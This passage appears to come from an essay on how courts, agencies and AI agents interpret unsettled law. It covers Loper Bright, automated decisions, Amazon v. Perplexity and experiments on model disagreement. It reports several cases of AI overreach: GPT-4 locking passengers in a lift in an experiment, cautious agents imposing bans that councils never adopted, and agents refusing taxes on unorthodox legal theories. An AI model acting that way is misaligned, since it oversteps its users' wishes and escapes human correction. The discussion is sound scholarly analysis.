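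Lower courts have had to decide what counts as a grant of discretion. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) contrasts two early appeals. In *Mayfield*, the court found that Congress had given the Labor Department some discretion, and it upheld the department's minimum salary for exempting white-collar workers from overtime pay. In *Moctezuma-Reyes*, an immigration case, the court found no such grant in a phrase about exceptional hardship and interpreted the phrase itself. *Loper Bright in Action* also describes *Restaurant Law Center*, in which the appeal court struck down a rule on tipped workers that a trial judge had upheld under *Chevron*. Unwritten Law's *How Loper Bright Is Changing the Courts* (2026) discusses a more recent case, in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Federal Communications Commission rule on "digital discrimination" in access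 to broadband.

An agency's reading can still count as evidence of what a statute means. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the Supreme Court said that judges may find such readings persuasive but are not bound by them. SCOTUSblog reports that in *VanDerStok*, which allowed the government to regulate kits of gun parts, the Court interpreted the law itself and cited the agency's matching, long-held view as confirmation. Hale thought of precedents in a similar way, as better evidence of the law than a private opinion. Judges in two federal circuits have disagreed about whether even this much respect for agency readings remains.

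*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided in March 2026, gave an agency considerably more authority. A person who seeks asylum in the United States on the basis of past harm must show that the harm amounted to "persecution". Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, explains that when the facts were undisputed, six circuits decided afresh whether the harm was persecution, while five deferred to the immigration authorities. The Supreme Court unanimously held that all appeal courts must defer if substantial evidence supports the agency's conclusion. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the ruling as a forerunner of three decisions at the end of the same term that gave the executive wide authority over immigration.

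The law can leave open whether a series of threats amounts to persecution, just as it can leave open whether a scooter is a vehicle. After *Urias-Orellana*, immigration officials largely make the choice about persecution in individual asylum cases, while courts still decide what the statute means in general. It is less clear whether other agencies have similar power. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) notes that the Court did not explain how *Loper Bright* affects questions that mix law and fact in other fields.

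In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, James Goodwin and Federico Holm found that agencies' interpretations won in 57 per cent of the cases they examined, compared with about 70 per cent under *Chevron*. Agencies did best where a court found that Congress had meant to give them discretion. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, on the other side of the debate, welcomes the lower figure in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) as a sign that judges are again deciding what the law is. A Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters had earlier said that agencies' success rates were holding fairly steady. The two percentages are hard to compare because the change in doctrine also affects which rules agencies issue and which ones people challenge. Neither figure shows whether the courts' readings are better than the agencies'.

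### Automated decisions in Germany

Germany has had a general rule on when an authority may leave a decision to a computer since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as given in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

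German lawyers use "discretion" here for a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to impose a penalty. A "margin of judgment" is freedom to decide whether the conditions are met, as when examiners assess a candidate's answer and a court will not mark it again. One provision, Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, allows public broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices without human involvement, but it also excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgment.

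Section 35a does not confine machines entirely to settled law. German courts ordinarily review an official's reading of a vague term in full, assuming that the term has one correct application, much as Roberts assumed in *Loper Bright*. The official then has no margin of judgment, so section 35a does not by itself exclude the term from automation. If the assumption is wrong and the term is indeterminate, whoever writes the software has to choose a reading. That choice then applies to every case the software handles, although it may never appear in a published rule.

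Section 35a looks likely to stay as it is. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee recommendation from May, contains amendments to the Act on matters such as electronic documents and deadlines, but none to section 35a. In Austria, a ministerial draft on the Parliament's website would create a general legal basis for fully automated written decisions, partly so that people can receive benefits without applying for them.

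### A letter that was not a decision

The issue in an Australian case was whether an office-holder had made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office more than a million dollars, including interest. In 2014 he received a letter, in a tax officer's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stating that this included interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and he still owed the interest. The officer had typed some details into a computer template that generated the letter, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

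In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that a letter from the tax office recorded a decision to waive interest, which the law empowered the office to do. The Full Federal Court rejected the argument by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

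Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process no longer fitted how governments work, now that automated systems handle so many applications. Anyone who received the letter would have taken it for a decision, and Pintarich could not have known what was in the officer's mind. If officials can disown a letter by showing that nobody thought about it, people cannot safely rely on what their government sends them.

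The majority's view fits Kelsen's description of a legal decision as an act of will, and it shows that holding an office may not be enough to create an individual norm. But a legislature can dispense with the requirement of a mental process, just as it can decide whose mental process counts. Some Australian statutes, including the Migration Act, allow a minister to arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treat its output as the minister's own. Where such a provision applies, a decision can be legally effective even though nobody considered the case.

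Kerr's concern about reliance is serious, but a court could protect people like Pintarich without calling the letter a decision. It could hold the tax office to a promise that someone had reasonably acted on, if the legislation allowed it.

### Judges and arbitrators with AI

Under Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), AI may support judges but should not replace them, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals form the preamble to a law. They explain the law and help courts interpret it, but do not themselves impose duties. The binding part of the Act classifies AI systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

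Recital 61 does not specify how much a judge must do for the decision to remain human. A judge who reads a machine's draft, checks its reasoning and signs it has probably made the final decision. It is less clear that a judge who signs two hundred drafts in an afternoon has done so.

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties to a contract, who can agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute. Courts will usually enforce the award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it.

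An award can bind the parties on a point their contract leaves open because they agreed to accept somebody's choice. Their consent cannot authorise a rule for other builders. Since a human arbitrator issues the award, the association does not have to show that courts would enforce an award that only a machine had approved. But if an arbitrator merely signed whatever the system produced, a losing party might object that the person with authority had decided nothing, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*.

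### Tools and delegates

The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr gave the best-known defence of government by algorithm in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). US law limits how far Congress can hand over its powers, and how far an agency can pass its own powers to outsiders. Coglianese and Lehr argued that machine learning need not breach either limit, because officials can use an algorithm as a tool without delegating power to it, just as an agency that measures air pollution does not delegate authority to the instrument. Officials must also specify mathematically what the algorithm should optimise, so humans still set the goal. Courts have worried most about delegation to private companies that might use public power for their own profit, and an algorithm has no business interests.

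The argument works well when there is a fact to measure. A pollution monitor's reading can be correct or incorrect, and an official who relies on it leaves the monitor no legal choice to make. The argument is weaker when the law is indeterminate, because there may be no correct answer for the instrument to detect.

Suppose a statute lets an agency refuse a licence to anyone who is "unfit", and the agency trains a model to match its past decisions. Officials chose the training data, but when a new applicant combines facts that no earlier applicant did, the line between fit and unfit comes from the model. No official drew that line or knows where it runs. One could say that the officials adopted it when they adopted the model. In that case they made something very like a general rule, which they cannot state and may have had no power to make without public consultation.

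Coglianese and Lehr could reply that heads of agencies have never made every decision themselves. English courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that a civil servant's decision can count as the minister's own, even if the minister never sees the file. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that the person named in the statute must consider each case. But a civil servant holds a public office, can notice that a case raises a question nobody has answered, and can refer it to a superior. A model could flag unusual cases for an official, which would make it much more convincing to describe the model as a tool. Without some such arrangement, the official who has the authority does not make the choice.

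The same problem could arise in the park. Suppose the warden buys a camera that recognises vehicles and prints penalty notices, and sets it to look for cars. The bylaw clearly covers cars, and the warden has decided to penalise every driver. The camera is therefore a tool, provided the council allows the warden to decide all such cases in advance. Now suppose the manufacturer's software also counts scooters as vehicles, and the warden has never thought about scooters. A scooter rider's notice would carry the warden's name, but an engineer chose that reading of "vehicle", and the bylaw gave the engineer no power over anyone.

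## Whether an AI agent without legal authority makes law

The engineer who trained the warden's camera had no power over riders, but the notices went out in the name of an official who did. An AI agent that works for a private person does not act in an official's name. Suppose the rider no longer reads the sign at the park gate and instead asks an AI agent on her phone to get her across town by nine. The agent finds the bylaw but no ruling on scooters, and treats a scooter as something other than a "vehicle". In her name, it hires a scooter that can drive itself short distances and sends it through the gate to meet her at the bandstand.

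*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be "law-following", meaning they refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means. A law-following agent has to interpret the bylaw before it acts, to tell legal options from illegal ones. Kelsen, Cardozo, the classical declaratory theorists and Dworkin were not writing about such agents, so the four answers below are inferences from their theories.

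### Kelsen's answer

On Kelsen's theory, the agent's reading creates no norm, however much case law the agent has read, because the legal order does not empower it to give an authentic interpretation of the bylaw. The warden can still order the scooter out. A judge can later hold that the agent misread the bylaw, and the rider will then owe the £50.

Only someone who is subject to a norm can observe it, so strictly speaking the agent cannot observe the bylaw as a careful rider does. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons. Telling them to follow the law is at present like telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a New York court said much the same about chimpanzees in 2014. For now, the rider observes or breaks the bylaw, and the agent is a tool she uses to do so.

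O'Keefe considers two ways to make sense of an AI agent that breaks the law. On the "fictive" approach, an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. On the "actual" approach, the law would impose duties on agents themselves and could do so without giving them any rights. O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, mainly because agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a court would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.

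Either approach would let people say that the agent observes the bylaw, but not that it applies the bylaw, because a duty to obey a norm does not include a power to decide cases under it.

### The contract made through the agent

Hiring the scooter is an exception, because Kelsen counted people who make contracts among those who create norms. The rider has told her agent to use her power to make a contract. When the agent accepts the hire company's offer, she comes under a duty to pay £6 and return the scooter on time. The agent may have picked the company, the price and the hours, but it used her power to make the contract.

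*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, summarises the ordinary rule about agents. An agent's agreement binds the person the agent acts for if she authorised it, or if the other side could reasonably believe she had. So if the rider wanted a scooter for one morning and the agent hired it for a month, she might owe a month's rent. Courts developed that rule for human agents. Since an AI agent is not a legal person, a court might instead treat it as the rider's tool and its messages as her own. Either way, the contract binds her because the law lets her make contracts.

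The exception does not extend to the bylaw. Suppose the company also uses an AI agent, and the two agents negotiate a clause stating that an electric scooter is not a vehicle. The clause might affect the rider and the company, for example if their contract charges extra for taking a "vehicle" off the road. It does not bind the warden, who never agreed to it. The rider had no power to decide what the bylaw means, so she could not give that power to her agent.

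People can also give an AI system the power to decide by contract. Where the law allows it, the rider and the company could agree that the company's software will settle disputes about damage. Its finding about a scratched wheel may then bind them both, much as an arbitrator's award would. The software would have delegated authority, but only over damage disputes between those two parties.

### Cardozo's answer and the declaratory answer

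Cardozo holds that judges may legislate to fill gaps in the law because constitutional custom gives their office that power. An AI agent could work through all four of his methods, compare the scooter with mopeds and bicycles, look up what worried the council, and weigh pedestrians' safety against riders' convenience. Its answer would resemble a good lawyer's advice to a client, but it would not fill the gap, because no court has to follow it.

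Under Cardozo's theory, the conduct of AI agents can still matter indirectly, because courts look to common practice when they decide how much care people owe one another. If AI agents one day drive most scooters in parks at walking pace, a court might adopt walking pace as the standard of reasonable care. The court would then be making a rule whose content came mostly from the conduct of AI agents.

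A declaratory theorist would say that the agent has acted on a belief about the law, or on something that works like a belief. Hale trusted judges over private persons because judges were learned and had sworn to follow the law. An AI agent may be learned, but it has taken no such oath. Hale also gave weight to agreement between judges, but agreement between copies of a model counts for little because their judgments are largely not independent.

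Sachs's version of the theory, which relies on the legal profession's customs, gives AI agents slightly more room to influence the law. If lawyers came to accept a model's reading as correct, the law might change, but the model could not change it just by repeating the reading.

### Whether Dworkin's freedom extends to an agent

If Dworkin was right that hard cases have correct answers, the agent may have found the correct answer about scooters. Either way, its reading adds nothing to the law, and later judges do not have to make their theories fit it. They would have to do so for a court's ruling, even a mistaken one.

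Dworkin also thought that citizens may act on their own reasonable view of a doubtful law, at their own risk. If the rider has thought about the bylaw and tells her agent to act on her view, she is using that freedom and the agent is her instrument. But in the example she does not know the law is doubtful, so she has formed no view of it and bears a risk she did not choose. Because she only wanted to be on time, it is hard to extend to her the leniency that Dworkin wanted for people with a considered view.

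Dworkin's point that disobedience brings better arguments before the courts gives some support to agents that act on reasonable readings. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that AI systems that never resisted the law, or never contested an entrenched interpretation of it, would create new and perhaps harder problems. But disobedience helps the courts only if somebody then argues the case, and judges would have nothing to consider if agents crossed the park every morning and automatically paid the occasional £50.

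Dworkin's premises best support the conclusion that the freedom to act on one's own reading of doubtful law belongs to citizens. An AI agent can act under that freedom only for a user who knows the law is in doubt and has adopted the reading as her own.

### One reading in millions of cases

Apart from the contract, the agent makes no law under any of the four theories. The argument that it makes law in effect uses "makes law" in a looser sense, to mean that conduct sets a pattern for other people without having legal force.

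One rider's reading of the sign affects one scooter. Suppose that a single model runs the agents of two million riders, in four hundred towns whose bylaws all ban "vehicles" from parks. If the model always reads the word the same way, scooters will enter all four hundred parks or none. Its reading then covers a whole class of people and cases, as a general norm does. A new version of the model could reverse that reading overnight. Kolt and colleagues observe that nobody designed existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. Lawmakers have usually assumed that those following a rule have human limits and that officials will enforce it only some of the time. They have tacitly accepted that drivers sometimes break traffic laws, and a self-driving car that obeyed every one, even with a desperately ill passenger, would disrupt that practice.

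The pattern is still not a binding norm. No rider has a duty to follow the model's reading, and a warden in any of the towns may reject it. Once a court rules that scooters are vehicles, the developer has to change the model or leave its users to pay the penalties.

This correction works much better for permissive readings than for strict ones. If agents send scooters into parks, wardens issue notices, some riders challenge them, and judges rule. But if agents treat scooters as vehicles and keep them out, wardens have no reason to issue notices, so no case reaches a judge. Riders in four hundred towns then live under a ban that their councils may never have adopted, and most will not know that it rests on a doubtful reading. A hire company could ask a court to declare that scooters are allowed, but it would first have to notice the problem and think it worth a lawsuit. Courts are therefore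 less likely to find and correct a cautious agent's mistakes, even though caution may seem the safer design.

If this is lawmaking in effect, the developer has a better claim to be the lawmaker than the agent does. Kolt and colleagues say somebody must make several choices before an AI system can follow the law, including which jurisdiction's law it should follow and how it should interpret that law. The system might keep to the words of a rule or read them in light of the rule's purpose. A developer who chooses purpose influences the outcome for scooters in every town, even without knowing about any of the bylaws. But the reading of "vehicle" itself could result from training, without anyone at the company having chosen it.

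The argument from scale also assumes that agents read the law uniformly. Different models do not always agree, and even agents running on the same model might disagree if they favour their users. The rider's agent might find that scooters are allowed, while an agent working for a walkers' association finds that they are banned. That would be ordinary advocacy and would set no general pattern. The argument is strongest for agents that look for the best reading whoever their user is, which a law-following design arguably requires.

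### The circularity argument

Kolt and colleagues are also concerned about AI systems that help to produce law, for instance by drafting statutes, interpreting legal texts or writing judicial opinions. If the resulting law also governs AI systems, they are in effect writing their own law without legitimate authority. Requiring them to follow the law would then do less to keep them under human control, because they would have shaped the standard they have to meet.

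The objection to AI agents shaping the laws that govern them cannot rest on circularity alone, because citizens of a democracy also write their own laws through elected representatives. Citizens, however, have a recognised right to do so. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI systems' role in lawmaking and keeping people able to make the important decisions and to intervene. This would help when a court or ministry uses AI, but it would not stop private agents' interpretations from entering the law indirectly, through judges who come to regard whatever the agents do as normal and lawful.

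### How employers' readings became the courts' readings

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described a process of this kind among employers, in which the organisations a law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means. She called it "legal endogeneity". *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on federal employment discrimination cases, and *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won.

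The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes prohibit discrimination at work, but they leave much unclear about how employers should comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. None of the statutes explicitly required these measures, and research has found that many of the most common ones do little for women and minorities. The measures spread anyway, as lawyers told employers that the measures would protect them and then relied on them in court, and judges began to treat them as signs that an employer had not discriminated.

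The researchers searched a legal database of 34,578 trial court opinions and 16,604 appeal court opinions under the relevant statutes. They put the opinions in date order and took every fiftieth. If one did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they took the next that did. This gave them 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students, each with at least 100 hours of training, recorded how the judges had treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure.

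The researchers said that a judge "deferred" to such a measure if the judge used it as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. Krieger and colleagues give the example of *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

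Trial judges deferred to at least one measure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. The change was sharper in the appeal courts, where the researchers found no deference before 1980 but deference in almost 30 per cent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Employers tended to win more often when judges deferred. Employees won at least part of their case in 43 per cent of the opinions. In a statistical model that controlled for the type of case, the court and the employee's characteristics, each measure to which a judge deferred was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of such a win. Judges deferred almost twice as often as they examined a measure and found it adequate, and the drop in employees' odds was nearly as large.

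A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy only to justify the result, and Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out from written opinions. But the link remained when they compared opinions by the same judge, and also in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case without trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

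Employers did not make law by adopting these policies, which were only a widespread practice until courts gave that practice legal weight. The Supreme Court did so in two 1998 harassment cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, which made complaint procedures relevant to whether an employer was liable. On both Kelsen's and Cardozo's theories, the Court made the general norm, but employers had done much to shape the options available to the Court.

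The readings of AI agents could enter the law in the same way. Suppose a self-driving scooter injures a walker in the park, and the hire company shows that a widely used law-following agent had approved the route. A judge might take the approval as a sign of lawful conduct without asking how the agent had read the bylaw. If other judges did the same, the model's reading would acquire legal force. Since developers train models on large collections of case law, a later model could then pick up the earlier model's reading from the courts' opinions and treat it as settled, which is the circular process that Kolt and colleagues describe. The employment cases make this plausible, but they concern human institutions over 35 years and do not show that judges will defer to AI.

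### Whether an interpreter must answer to voters

Supporters of law-following AI often appeal to the law's legitimacy. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the argument that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate constraint on AI agents than moral principles from outside the law. *Law*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, calls law "a legitimate aggregation of values".

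One can object that law keeps this legitimacy only when someone democratically accountable interprets it. The council that banned vehicles is accountable to the town's voters. If its bylaw does not settle whether scooters are vehicles, whoever settles the question adds something the council did not decide. *Law* notes that a flexible standard gives judges more power over outcomes than a precise rule does. When an AI agent interprets the standard first and nobody takes the matter to court, some of that power passes to the agent's developer, whom voters cannot remove.

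Stated that strictly, the objection would also apply to the rider who reads the sign at the gate, since she answers to no voters either, and it would raise doubts about federal judges with life tenure. A more defensible version applies only to interpretations that nobody can correct. The rider's reading is harmless to democracy because the warden, the judge and finally the council can override it. According to Lawfare, another advantage of law over morality is that law has such established procedures for resolving disputes about what it means. These procedures work only on disputes that somebody brings, so the objection is most serious for strict readings, which keep people out of parks without producing a case.

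### Companies, accountants and platforms

A sceptic may reply that none of this is new. An accounting firm that decides a doubtful expense is deductible may apply that reading to thousands of clients. A video platform decides for all its users how much of a song they may copy, often when no court has settled the question. Employers' policies shaped discrimination law for decades before AI agents existed. People rarely call these firms legislators, and the sceptic sees no better reason to call an AI agent one.

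The reply refutes the claim that scale alone turns a private reading into law. It is less reassuring about the consequences, because in the employment cases the private readings coincided with defeats for the people the statutes were meant to protect. AI agents also differ from these older interpreters in ways that could make the problem worse.

Unlike an accountant, an AI agent has no legal duties and no licence to lose. An agent that merely does what its user intends also lacks the fear of prison or disgrace that restrains a human adviser. If it causes harm, the user or the developer may have to pay. Participants in the workshop that Lawfare describes disagreed about how well such liability would work. Some thought that rules like those making employers liable for their staff would give private companies enough incentive to prevent harm. Others pointed out that companies insure themselves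 against such claims, and that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have improved security much.

The speed at which an interpretation spreads also matters. Employers' policies spread over decades through many separate lawyers and managers, so courts had time to examine them, though they often failed to. A model's reading of the law can reach all its users on the day the model is released, before any judge has considered the question.

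An AI agent's reading of a rule may also be harder to find. The employee in *Leopold* lost, but she could read her employer's policy and point to the sentence that sent her back to her harasser. A model's reading of "vehicle" may not be written down anywhere. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the specifications and standing instructions that developers give their models. These would reveal a general preference for words over purposes, but probably not whether the model counts a scooter as a vehicle. Developers could go further and publish how their agents answer common unsettled questions. Councils and hire companies could then challenge a reading before agents had applied it to a million journeys. They can seldom do this with the advice that accountants give their clients in private.

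## How an AI agent can act where the law is unsettled

Publishing an agent's interpretations of the law would let people challenge them, but the agent still needs a way to reach them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that serve their users loyally, but only within the law. Earlier scholars of law-abiding machines mostly imagined engineers translating a few rules into code, because they assumed that computers could not reason with open-textured words such as "vehicle". Language models can already read a statute in ordinary language and search for the cases that interpret it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to follow a broad body of law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They expect future agents to track legal changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

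An agent told to follow the law can easily refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to steal a rival's passwords. That instruction helps much less when the law leaves open whether an order is illegal. The agent could then act on its own best reading of the law, predict what a court would decide, ask a human, or decline to act. These options can lead to different conduct in the same case, as a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity illustrates.

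### A customer's permission and a shop's refusal

Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If the user has logged in, the assistant can use their account.

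On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's shopping sites (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argued that its conditions of use require agents to identify themselves.

So the customer had given the agent permission, but the shop had refused it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking statute from 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". It does not specify whose permission counts when an agent uses a customer's login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had agreed.

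Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that precedent in March 2026, when she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. She reasoned, according to FindLaw, that Perplexity had the customers' permission but lacked Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that she ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order about a week later.

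On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. They received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not amount to entering Amazon's system. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had ruled on how the hacking statute applies to AI agents.

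The judges kept the ruling narrow. They acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents and denied that they were establishing "a new legal regime", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and said Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

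Capps, who thinks American law directs judges to one outcome in nearly all cases, could say that the hacking statute determined the answer all along. But an agent has to act before anyone knows the answer. Suppose in January 2026, while Amazon's lawsuit is pending and no court has ruled, a customer asks such an agent to order coffee filters through her Amazon account.

### Acting on the agent's own reading

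An agent that acts on its own best reading of the law has about as much choice as a judge in a hard case. In January, it could have compared itself to a browser that fills in a customer's address at the checkout, as Perplexity did, or to a human shopper, as Amazon did. At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the customer gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. He said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal without adopting any of these comparisons.

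Developers could narrow the choice by giving the agent a method of interpretation. Lawfare's 2026 workshop report asks whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who keeps to a statute's words, or a purposivist, who reads them in light of the statute's aim. It also asks how an agent should resolve trade-offs built into legal rules, such as those between consumers and corporations. Designers have to make these decisions, and society has to be comfortable with agents carrying them out automatically on a large scale.

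In the coffee-filter case, a textualist agent might have reasoned, much as the Ninth Circuit later did, that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, that "whoever" means a person, and that the person here is the customer. A purposivist agent would first have to decide what the statute was for. If Congress wanted to keep out intruders, a customer's order from her own account looks harmless. If Congress wanted owners to control who enters their computers, Amazon's refusal counts heavily. So a developer who chooses purposivism still leaves the agent with an important choice between purposes.

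The Ninth Circuit also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. Lenity protects people from punishment under unclear laws, but it would be a poor guide to an agent's conduct because the agent would treat every serious doubt as permission.

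O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents reasoning for themselves could reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions. For example, an agent might devise an ingenious argument that a tax nearly everyone pays is unconstitutional, and stop paying it on its user's behalf. A lawyer with the same theory would normally warn the client that no court had accepted it. Dworkin's ideal judge may also reach a theory nobody has held before, but real judges publish their reasons and usually face an appeal, whereas an agent could act on its theory the same day.

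### How far models agree about rules

Different models also give different answers to more ordinary questions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly outbreak and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. Asimov's rule covers harm from both infection and confinement, so the model had to decide which was worse.

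For their main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. This constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, a model uses these principles to criticise and compare responses, and developers train it on the results. If the judging model applies a principle inconsistently, the trained model learns from inconsistent signals. A rule such as "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury in one judgment and hurt feelings in the next.

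Five models judged whether 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the tested scenarios, and for two of those rules, in more than 85 per cent.

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of models that gave answer i. If all five agree, H is zero. If three find that a response complies with a rule and two find that it does not, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so

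H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits. With two possible answers, the maximum is 1 bit, which requires an even split, and five models cannot split evenly.

Luxi He and colleagues then tested two remedies modelled on legal practice. They told the models to follow particular interpretive strategies, 12 in all, much as courts use canons of construction. They also rewrote ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. Both significantly reduced entropy.

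Some of the original disagreement may have come from mistakes rather than from open rules. If each of five models independently gave the wrong answer in 13 per cent of scenarios, they would fail to agree about half the time, even if every scenario had a right answer. To disagree in 85 per cent of scenarios, each would have to be wrong in nearly a third of them, so mistakes are a less likely explanation for the two rules that produced the most disagreement.

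Agreement among models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. If someone rewrites "No vehicles in the park" as "No motorised vehicles, including scooters", five models will probably agree that scooters are banned, but the person who rewrote the rule made that decision. Instructing the models to read rules broadly could have much the same effect, less publicly. This is acceptable for a company's own rules, because the company may decide what they mean, but a developer has no such authority over a town's bylaw.

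The experiment used rules for AI systems and older open models as judges. Statutes often come with definitions, precedents and a record of why the legislature passed them, which might reduce disagreement. Current models may also be more consistent.

### Models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave the newer GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a road accident. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while judges in the original experiment had done so in about half of cases.

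These results are encouraging for cases in which the law has a clear answer, but they do not show how a model should decide when precedents support both sides. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Choi 2025) found that models' readings of legal language depended heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of model. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama et al. 2025) found that changing the format of a question could also lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with those of ordinary people.

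In a study described in Lawfare, models and human jurors judged negligence in similar ways. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think costs and benefits should matter more. A model that shares jurors' habits may help predict what a jury will decide, but that does not make its judgment legally correct.

Choi and Purushothama's group tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. If they are not, a customer could get permission for her coffee filters by rephrasing her request. But even a model that gave the same answer however the question was phrased would be choosing that answer if the law had left the question open.

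### Predicting what a court would decide

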